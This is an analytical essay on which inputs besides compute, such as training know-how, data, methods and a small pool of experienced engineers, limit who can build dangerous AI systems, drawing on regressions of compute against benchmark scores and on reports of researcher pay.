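# Barriers other than compute to building dangerous AI systems

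## The inputs to a capable AI system and who can assemble them

Building a large AI model takes computing hardware, the money to run it, skilled people, data, tested methods and a lot of know-how that engineers gain only by doing the work. Governments have concentrated on the hardware. Few factories make the most advanced chips, and compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, is fairly easy to measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that such rules treat scale as a natural bottleneck and become less effective if developers can gain capability some other way. Caputo expected the gains from scale to run out, which has not happened, but the rules do depend on scale remaining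 a bottleneck. If hardware stopped being the obstacle, the number of actors able to build something dangerous would depend on the other inputs.

### From raw text to a working model

The companies behind most frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) publish little about how they make them. The K2 Team (2026) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence disclosed much more in *K2-Horizon*, releasing the code, the training logs and much of the data behind six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

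Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, about 10 trillion of them synthetic (generated by software). Because a mistake at full scale is so expensive, the team settled its main choices beforehand on small models: how fast the model should adjust, how much text to process per step, and which mixture of sources to use. Even so, the loss, a measure of prediction error, kept jumping upwards with little warning during the full run, and the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model 29 times in the first of the run's two phases. A shorter stage followed, on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. It increased the amount of text the model can handle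 at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000, and it introduced records of work by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a terminal and a browser.

Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. Post-training turns it into a model that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. Part of this is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked demonstrations. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. Each task needs an RL environment, the software in which the model acts, with a grader attached. The K2 Team used sandboxed computers, search engines and simulated users to train five specialist versions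 of its largest model, then merged them into one. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

A developer at this stage needs demonstrations, practice tasks and graders that the model cannot fool. It also needs a decent base model, because RL cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Methods also do not carry over cleanly from one model to the next. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics RL to a late version of its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team had to work around this by alternating mathematics with coding. The training recipe consists of fixes like this one, the model's design, the data mixture and the order of the stages.

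Developers test the model throughout this work and use the results to repair the data or the training. Testing requires people who know what to look for. The K2 Team checked whether its models would carry out malicious tasks but did not test for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a team can finish a capable model without learning whether it is dangerous in that respect. The credits list 13 core contributors for pretraining engineering and 30 for post-training data, with some names on several lists. Those numbers are not large, but they don't show how hard each person would be to replace.

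### What makes a system dangerous

A general-purpose system is dangerous when it can give serious help to someone mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, or when it can act at scale outside human control. Counting any help to a wrongdoer would set the bar too low, because criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

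Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, defines "catastrophically dangerous" systems more broadly. He includes systems that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, and systems that somebody could modify into either kind. This definition suits his aim of preserving a government's option to restrain AI later. It is less useful for asking who can build a dangerous system, because nearly every strong coding model might qualify.

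Narrow specialist systems need different inputs from large general models. Biological design tools, for example, do little besides predict or propose the structure of molecules such as proteins. They need specialist biological data and people who understand it, rather than trillions of tokens of web text or simulated offices to practise in. They can also need far less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the training compute of the protein predictor AlphaFold as about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the scientific assessment of that name, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. Misuse potential is some way short of a weapon, and Pilz and colleagues expect most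 dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models. But a limit on large training runs would cover almost none of the narrow tools, so data and expertise are the barriers that matter for them.

### Leading, catching up and borrowing

Arguments about the spread of AI often conflate who can reach a capability level first, who can match it later, and who can use a model that someone else built. A capability level here is a fixed performance threshold that is the same for every system, regardless of who built it or when.

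Reaching a new level of AI capability first is becoming more expensive, while matching an existing level is becoming cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling by Epoch AI in which the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. But better algorithms alone halve the compute needed to reach a given level roughly every eight months. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that smaller, cheaper open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have often replicated expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

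Using a finished model is easier still. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. But in an interview by Schneider and Hauser (2024), *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, the engineer Shawn Wang said that stolen weights are no use without matching code, which a thief can only sometimes reconstruct. His co-host Alessio Fanelli added that by the time someone who stole GPT-4 got it running, the model would be two years old. The thief could still do harm with it, but might be unable to build the next one.

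Which inputs are hard to get also depends on who is building the system. A rich company can pay for very large training runs and compete for the people who know how to manage them. A state may have as much money, along with powers that no company has, such as classifying research, directing its own institutions and sending spies. But rivals can cut it off from chips, and good engineers may not want to work for it. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), only a few countries have the compute, energy supply and technical talent for frontier development. A small group with modest funds, perhaps a few million dollars and a dozen people, cannot lead in general systems. It could realistically match an older capability level, use somebody else's model or build a narrow tool.

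### Why cheaper compute exposes the other inputs

According to Pilz and colleagues, the cost of performance depends on two factors. Hardware price performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations yield. Both have improved quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

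Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance each year, so the actors who spend most reach new levels of performance first. Efficiency gains can therefore spread an old capability widely while the leaders keep their advantage.

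To estimate the access effect, suppose a capability level costs K dollars in compute today, and the compute it requires falls by a factor g each year. An actor with a budget of B dollars can afford it after ln(K/B) / ln(g) years. Barnett collects estimates of g that run from 3 to 60. For a $500 million training run and a $1 million budget, the wait is 5.7 years if g is 3 and 1.5 years if g is 60, a difference large enough to call for very different policies. Any fall in chip prices would shorten both waits.

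As compute gets cheaper, a project's success depends more on people, data and practice tasks. A small group that cannot afford a $500 million training run never finds out whether it also lacks these other inputs, but it would find out quickly if the run cost $1 million. Pilz and colleagues treat compute as a main determinant of capability but say that access to a lot of it does not guarantee a powerful model, because large-scale training is a hard engineering problem that needs talented researchers.

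The model by Pilz and colleagues also assumes that everyone has equal access to efficiency gains. But an improvement in algorithmic efficiency is a method that someone has to find and learn to use. If the leader keeps it secret, effective compute (compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently a developer uses it) rises only for the leader. Pilz and colleagues concede that large investors may develop proprietary advances and widen their lead this way. Compute therefore gets cheaper for a follower partly because the follower has already overcome the barriers of know-how and method.

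Whether the leaders' advantage lasts depends on how one measures it. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a small one whose spending stays flat, and assume both benefit from the same progress in hardware and algorithms. On any score with a ceiling, such as a test marked out of 100, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. On a score without a ceiling, and given reasonably regular growth, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective training compute. If performance grows in line with log C, for example, the gap widens every year.

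A fixed capability level behaves like the score with a ceiling, in that a model that can give serious help with a pathogen is still dangerous when a far better model exists elsewhere. The access effect therefore matters most for the spread of a particular danger, though the mathematics does not show when that spread will happen. The performance effect matters for defence, since leaders could use their stronger models to detect and block attacks. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this always works, because even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

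### When an input is a real barrier

An input keeps people out only if it is necessary, scarce, and hard to replace with money, compute or some other input. Ordinary web text is necessary for a general model but not scarce. Compute has been both necessary and scarce for large training runs, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* ranks it before the other barriers because such runs can't happen without it. This ranking describes the order in which an actor meets the barriers, and one with enough compute may still fail at the next.

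Whether one input can replace another is the hardest condition to judge. The K2 Team's rollbacks are an example of compute replacing understanding, because engineers who do not know why the loss jumped can rewind and try again. The deepest rollback in the first phase discarded 4,217 training steps in a phase of 210,000, so a single failure of this sort was tolerable. Compute can also replace data by generating synthetic text. A group that lacks a method could in principle rediscover it, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that finding better algorithms takes experiments. Some of these need a great many operations, while others, such as tests of ways to spread work across machines, need few operations but many chips at once. One skill cannot always replace another either. Fanelli's list for a frontier project had specialists in algorithms,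 systems engineering and hardware, and he thought someone with an original idea could be stuck without the systems and hardware specialists.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines when a given actor first gets an adequate substitute for a model that its developer is withholding. The possible routes include independent development, theft, other developers' releases and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one). The actor waits only as long as the fastest route takes. If the actor can gather a route's inputs in parallel, the time that route takes depends on the slowest input. A scarce input can therefore be necessary for independent development and still delay nobody, because a quicker route doesn't require it. Having several slow routes can also shorten the wait. In Commey's model, each route succeeds at random at a constant rate, so four independent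 routes that would each take four years on average give access after one year on average. Real routes are less independent, since a cut in chip supplies could slow several at once.

Erosion time is how long a single barrier holds, measured from when the first developer reaches a result using a scarce input to when others reach the same result without privileged access to that input. If a company uses a secret training method to reach a certain capability level in January, and outsiders working from published papers reach it in October, the erosion time is nine months. A rival that reaches that level in March by hiring the company's engineers doesn't count, because it gained privileged access to the method. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead defines calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current capability. This compares two developers overall, so it combines the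 effects of every input, including chips.

Observed erosion times can mislead because they exist only for results that somebody reproduced and announced. If someone matched a result earlier in secret, the published time is too long. Results that nobody has yet reproduced are left out of the average, which makes barriers in general look weaker than they are.

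## How much of a model's ability compute explains

Erosion times describe one barrier at a time. One way to weigh the other inputs against compute is to estimate how well each of a large number of models should perform given its training compute, then compare that with its actual performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* The "secret sauce" would be whatever lets a developer consistently get more out of its compute than others do.

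### The regression

Their measure of ability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. They estimated each model's training compute c as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score y. The log-odds are zero at a score of 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. A percentage point counts for more near the top of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 68%.

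On the right-hand side, β₀ is a constant and β is the gain from ten times as much compute. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and captures progress shared by the whole field, such as published methods. The term ν captures how much better a developer's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period, whether because of private data, careful fine-tuning, good engineering or a stronger model used as a teacher. The residual ε is whatever is specific to one model.

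An advantage of δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β), and the same conversion applies to ν and ε. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79. At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) beat those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) by 0.69 log-odds, so shared progress made each unit of compute about 7.5 times as effective (10^(0.69/0.79)). The developer factors range from 2.3 for the Chinese company DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft and slightly more for Nvidia. Models from the same developer also differ in efficiency. After adjusting for compute, date and company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

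Microsoft's factor of 60.5 would raise a small developer's model from a test score of 20% to about 50%. The base-10 logarithm of 60.5 is 1.78, and multiplying that by 0.79 gives a gain of 1.41 log-odds. This gain multiplies the model's odds by about 4.1, from 0.25 to 1.02. Training compute at the frontier grew by more, about 5,000-fold in the same data. That adds 3.70 × 0.79 = 2.92 log-odds, enough to raise the same 20% to about 82%.

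The table below breaks down two changes. The first is the improvement in the best model between the first period and the last. The second is the change in the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%.

| Change in log-odds due to | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
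| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Growth in compute alone was enough to account for all of the improvement in the best model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90% at the frontier. GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half is specific to individual models.

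### Doubts about the frontier figure

The 5,000-fold growth is the weakest number in the analysis. GPT-4.5's compute is a guess by outsiders, and Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period only in this data set, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 4.1-fold a year for growth in the compute of notable models. At that rate, compute would have grown about ninefold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, adding only about 0.75 log-odds, roughly the same as shared progress.

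Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute rests on outside estimates, and compute again ranked first. The best model of the last period is then DeepSeek V3, which they enter at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is some 16 times the figure that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on V3. The gap is probably due to the formula 6 × N × D, which counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for any one token. With Epoch AI's figure, the extra compute since Llama 2 would account for about 0.55 of the 1.8 log-odds improvement, and better methods and data for most of the rest. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is probably too low for the same reason.

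The estimates also depend on which models are included. For the 61 larger models from major developers, β falls to 0.47 and the shared gain rises to 0.80 log-odds, which implies that shared progress was equivalent to a 51-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold increase. On these estimates, even if frontier compute grew 5,000-fold, it would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds, or two thirds.

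The factors for the leading companies are especially uncertain. OpenAI's is estimated at about 10, but the standard error on its developer term is nearly as large as the term itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the smaller half of the major developers' sample, so the data cannot show how well they would do with less compute. If the companies with the most compute also have the best engineers, some of the ability attributed to compute is due to the engineers' skill.

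Most of these findings come from one test. On another, a set of hard mathematics problems called MATH Level 5, Mertens and colleagues found that compute's share at the frontier was a little lower, at 73 to 75%. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, and the spread between individual models was 186-fold. Developers that aim at a particular skill can apparently achieve it with much less compute. This is also a reason to distrust high scores from small models, which their developers may have tuned to the test.

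The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become much more important. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. But they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and much of the gain came from RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models built on equally good base models improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. Better methods don't account for all of that improvement, because RL takes compute too, and developers publish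 too little about their post-training compute for anyone to separate the effects of compute and methods.

### Know-how hidden in the compute figure

A regression like this counts the operations that went into a finished model. It leaves out idle chips, failed runs, and teams that had the hardware but never produced a model worth releasing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. When the company buys more chips, the figure falls to 40% because the connections between them slow the work, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. An outsider would record more compute and no progress in methods, although without the engineering the company would have lost a third of its capacity.

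The essay's author has never trained a language model, but Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments and reached a similar view in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, on combinations of each year's public training recipe and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. Patel and Han argue that the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of research on models, because the main achievement of that research was to make large runs possible. As models and clusters grow, the signals that adjust the parameters can explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Experiments on small models cannot test this argument, but it is consistent with the K2 Team's trouble with jumps in the loss.

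OpenAI may have had compute that it could not use. Pachocki (2026) published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on RL. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of compute in quick succession. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, a lack of know-how held up one of the richest developers in the world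 for two years.

Compute and methods are also hard to separate because some methods improve efficiency more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Measured logarithmically, 88% of this gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

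The extrapolation is long, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objected that an earlier version extrapolated from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. But if the result is even roughly right, compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance only among developers who already have the methods that make large amounts of compute effective. The Transformer is public, so it is not a barrier. A secret method of the same kind would give the greatest benefit to the developer with the most compute, and a rival without it would still fall short after buying the same number of chips.

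### Why methods matter more at a fixed level

Among major developers, the compute behind the smallest model to score 15% fell about 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10²³ operations to 2.5 × 10²¹. Better methods and data are bound to dominate this comparison, because with the score held fixed they have to make up for the drop in compute. At the frontier, the leading developers all use good methods for their time, and a new record-holder has mostly differed from the previous one in size. Compute can therefore determine who leads, even though better methods later let others reach the same score with less of it.

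How far a particular dangerous capability spreads depends more on what it costs later developers to reach it than on who reaches it first. About half of the 50-fold saving at the 15% level, on a log scale, came from techniques specific to a developer. A follower using only shared methods would have saved 7.5-fold. If reaching that level initially cost $75 million in compute, it would later cost $10 million with shared methods alone and $1.5 million with the private techniques as well. A group with $2 million could reach it only if it had the private techniques.

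Those figures probably overstate what independent developers can do with little compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down one of its own larger models and retraining what was left, and the figure of 2.5 × 10²¹ operations covers only the retraining. Mertens and colleagues mention a nearly 8,000-fold fall in the compute needed when they include small developers, but many of those models were also built from existing ones, made by other developers. The 770 models in their leaderboard data with a known training set share 211 base models. A score of 15% on MMLU-Pro is also far below a dangerous level of ability, and nobody knows whether the compute needed to reach that level will fall at the same rate.

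Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new methods than small ones. This need not contradict the evidence above, because the scale at which they find little progress is 10¹⁶ operations, about 250,000 times less than Minitron's retraining took. They also left their estimates for better data, which they took from other people's work, out of the main total. A company with a few million dollars has gained a lot from a decade of research, though somebody with a few chips at home may have gained little.

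### Whether better methods can make up a tenfold gap

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. On Mertens and colleagues' main estimate, having a tenth of the compute lowers a score of 69% to 50%. Developer factors of 60 and a 41-fold spread between models look more than large enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. But a poorer developer catches up only through methods that the richer one lacks or cannot use as well, because an improvement that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

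Epoch AI considers three ways a poorer developer could make up for having less compute. The first is to invent better methods. A poorer developer may try frugal or risky ideas that a richer company would not, but the richer company can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and OpenAI and Google came up with many of the most important advances, including reasoning models. The second is to copy the leaders. This saves some research, but the leaders can copy back, and a new training run takes perhaps three months even for a developer that knows exactly what to do. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works. The third is to train on the outputs of a leader's model. This favours the poorer developer, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold.

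Epoch AI judges that all this probably adds up to less than a factor of ten, but the evidence is patchy, and Epoch AI does not rule out a factor of ten or more. By its estimates, DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with about a tenth of the training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning could change the ranking again, but the reasoning breakthrough came from OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

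A tenfold gap in compute could shut a company out of the lead but delay its access to a particular dangerous capability by only about a year. Epoch AI reviewed estimates of progress in methods and data, and its best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could obtain these improvements, it would reach the same level a year after the leader, or between seven months and 3.3 years after across that range.

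### The compute needed to find new methods

A follower that cannot obtain a method has to discover it, which also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* traced 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek V3 back to the papers that introduced them, and estimated the compute used in each paper's experiments. Many of the methods needed little. The original work on the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations, typically because they perform the same calculation more efficiently. About half of the methods would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and a similar share with no more than eight H100s, a chip common in AI data centres.

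However, discovering new methods is taking more compute. Among methods that took a significant number of operations to discover, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the median such method will take 10²⁴ operations to discover by 2028, and the median hardware used to discover a new method will be about 1,000 H100s. A small group could not afford that much hardware, but a rich company or a state could.

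These numbers cover only the successful experiments in the first paper on each method. Researchers also use compute on ideas that fail and on checking that promising ones still work in bigger models. Those checks are hard to skip because many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, said in remarks reported by Epoch AI. An idea can also look weak at small scale and work well at large scale. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵, so a group that could test it only at the smaller scale might well drop it. However, the published experiments may have used more compute than they needed, because researchers with plenty of it have little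 reason to use it sparingly.

Labour can replace some of this compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from recent evidence that extra work by AI systems has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of compute for experiments. This is evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits discovery, although Davidson still thinks it could become a limit later. The evidence is weaker for a group with eight chips, which would run short of compute for experiments much sooner than a leading developer.

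## The few people who can lead a large training run, and how they move

Compute for experiments is of little use to a developer without someone who can decide which experiments to run and how much to commit based on the results. In a large training run, a few people make these decisions. They choose the model's design based on trials with small models, set the data mixture and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. When the loss jumps, they decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy of the model or stop the run.

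### What leading a run involves

David Luan led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later ran an AI laboratory at Amazon. In a 2025 interview by Heath, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, he contrasted training with ordinary software. One engineer can build a word processor's save feature while another builds its cloud storage, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. A training run produces a single set of weights, so decisions about pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and the speed of the finished model all affect one another, sometimes unpredictably. Someone has to understand all of these well enough to make trade-offs among them.

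Faults are hard to trace for the same reason. While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers saw several different symptoms and at first suspected their most complicated internal code, according to a summary of their account by TIMEWELL, a company that writes about AI for businesses. A single bug in a rarely used part of a basic function caused all of the symptoms, and the team had considered it the least likely explanation.

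While people look for a fault like that, the leader has to decide whether to keep the run going. Suppose the cluster costs $1 million a day whether or not it is doing useful work, and $100 million of the run remains. Stopping for a week to search costs $7 million. If a week is long enough to find the fault, stopping is worthwhile whenever the fault has more than a 7% chance of ruining the rest of the run. Nobody can look that probability up, but an engineer who has watched several large runs go wrong will make a better guess than one who has only read about them.

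Few people have had the chance to watch a large training run. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智能涌现, reports that only a few big companies and top laboratories have enough compute and data to give anyone experience with ten thousand chips, and that they put very few of their own staff in charge. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million), so companies are reluctant to let beginners practise. A shortage of chips therefore also causes a shortage of people who know how to use them, which can persist even after a country obtains more chips.

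### How many people can do it

Most estimates come from recruiters and managers. A recruiter called York told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. That figure is based on one recruiter's knowledge of the market. A ByteDance human resources employee said that when the company began a concentrated search for core researchers in 2024, it drew up a list of only a few hundred names. The list was for hiring, so it presumably left out ByteDance's own researchers and included some people who had never led a run.

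A rough check supports York's figure. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) said about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pretraining. Another recruiter told 智能涌现 that each large company has 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan a year, all well known in the industry. Multiplying these two estimates gives 120 to 240 people. The check isn't fully independent, because recruiters talk to one another, and it uses high pay as a proxy for having led a run.

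Luan told Heath that he would trust fewer than 150 people in the world with a giant compute budget. He thought perhaps another 500 would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150, and he put the total at under 1,000. Luan's 150 for the whole world and York's 200 for China cannot both be right by the same standard. Luan had spent his career at American companies and may know few of the engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou, or he may be stricter. No comparable count seems to exist for the United States alone, and it cannot be worked out by subtracting one of these figures from the other.

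Journalists have reported similar estimates. Eight sources told Reuters that the elite group numbers anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand people (*OpenAI, Google, xAI in fierce battle for superstar AI talent*). Mealha (2026) wrote that perhaps only a few hundred people could build frontier systems at scale (*Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*).

Author lists at least name people who worked on a particular model. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* identifies a "key team" of 31 top contributors at DeepSeek. The K2 Team lists 13 core contributors for pretraining engineering. Neither list shows who made the decisions, and some of the people named may have excelled at one component without being able to run the whole project. Still, a developer seems to need a few dozen strong people, only some of whom have to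 be leaders.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees that the pool is small. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) quotes him as guessing that there are "many thousands of people that we could find" and tens or hundreds of thousands worldwide who are capable of the work. He thought rival companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names". Altman was talking about people who could discover the remaining ideas for superintelligence, which takes talent more than experience of large runs. He also had a reason to play down the value of staff whom Meta was trying to hire from OpenAI. But his distinction between people who could learn the work and people who already have is important, because the size of the first group limits how large the second could become.

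The pool of competent engineers is much larger. Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the British firm Zeki Data used public information to count 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. That is about 140 for every person on Luan's shortlist. The count leaves out managers and executives, some of whom may well lead training runs.

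### What their pay shows

People who can lead a large training run are expensive to hire, as we would expect if they are as scarce as recruiters believe. Even before the current race, top pay was rising much faster in industry than in universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to their employment records. Earnings at the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, measured in 2015 dollars, while in universities they rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

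Reuters reported that by 2025 top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year and Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million. Top engineers at big technology companies averaged $542,000 in salary and shares. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* put Meta's largest packages at $300 million over four years. In China in 2026, specialists in pretraining, post-training and infrastructure with three to five years' experience routinely got 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more, according to Tech Planet reporting summarised by ChinaTechNews. Recruiters told Tech Planet that offers below 20 million yuan were no longer competitive for senior DeepSeek researchers.

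The highest figures are disputed. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay, and Ma mentions a report of one offer above $1 billion. 宁 (2026) reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real, and that a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. These accounts are compatible, since some offers may not have been accepted and a package that builds up over four years may have been described as a signing bonus.

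宁 also argues that such pay reflects the buyers' circumstances more than the researchers' abilities. A company bids according to what it would lose if a rival got the researcher, so the price depends on how much money the rivals have and where they think the bottleneck is. One Chinese company seems to behave this way. An employee told 智能涌现 that the company lists a competitor's ten most important people and tries to hire them all. If they refuse, it encourages them to start their own companies and helps them find investors. The company gains from their leaving the competitor even if it never employs them.

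Pay can also rise because training runs get more expensive, even if experienced leaders become no scarcer. If a leader raises the chance that a run succeeds by five percentage points, that is worth $5 million on a $100 million run and $50 million on a $1 billion run. High pay also goes to some people who have never led a training run. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance in 2026 described a package of 6 million yuan.

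However, rivalry alone doesn't explain why experienced specialists earn so much more than other researchers at the same companies. Ordinary front-line researchers in China get 2 to 3 million yuan, a third or less of what the core specialists get, although the same rich companies are bidding for both. For rivalry to raise pay this much, the specialists must also be scarce. When a large Chinese company offered triple pay to engineers at model start-ups in late 2025, the start-ups had to raise pay to about 10 million yuan to keep them. They would have had no reason to do so if they could have found equally good replacements within a few months. The pay is therefore good evidence that experienced people are hard to replace quickly, but we can infer little from it about how many there are or how long it would take to train more.

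The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for a 2023 report. According to figures quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 90% credited specialised knowledge, talent or skills for the success of their most important recent project, while 52% credited large amounts of compute and 51% unique data. More respondents also said they would spend extra funding on talent than on compute.

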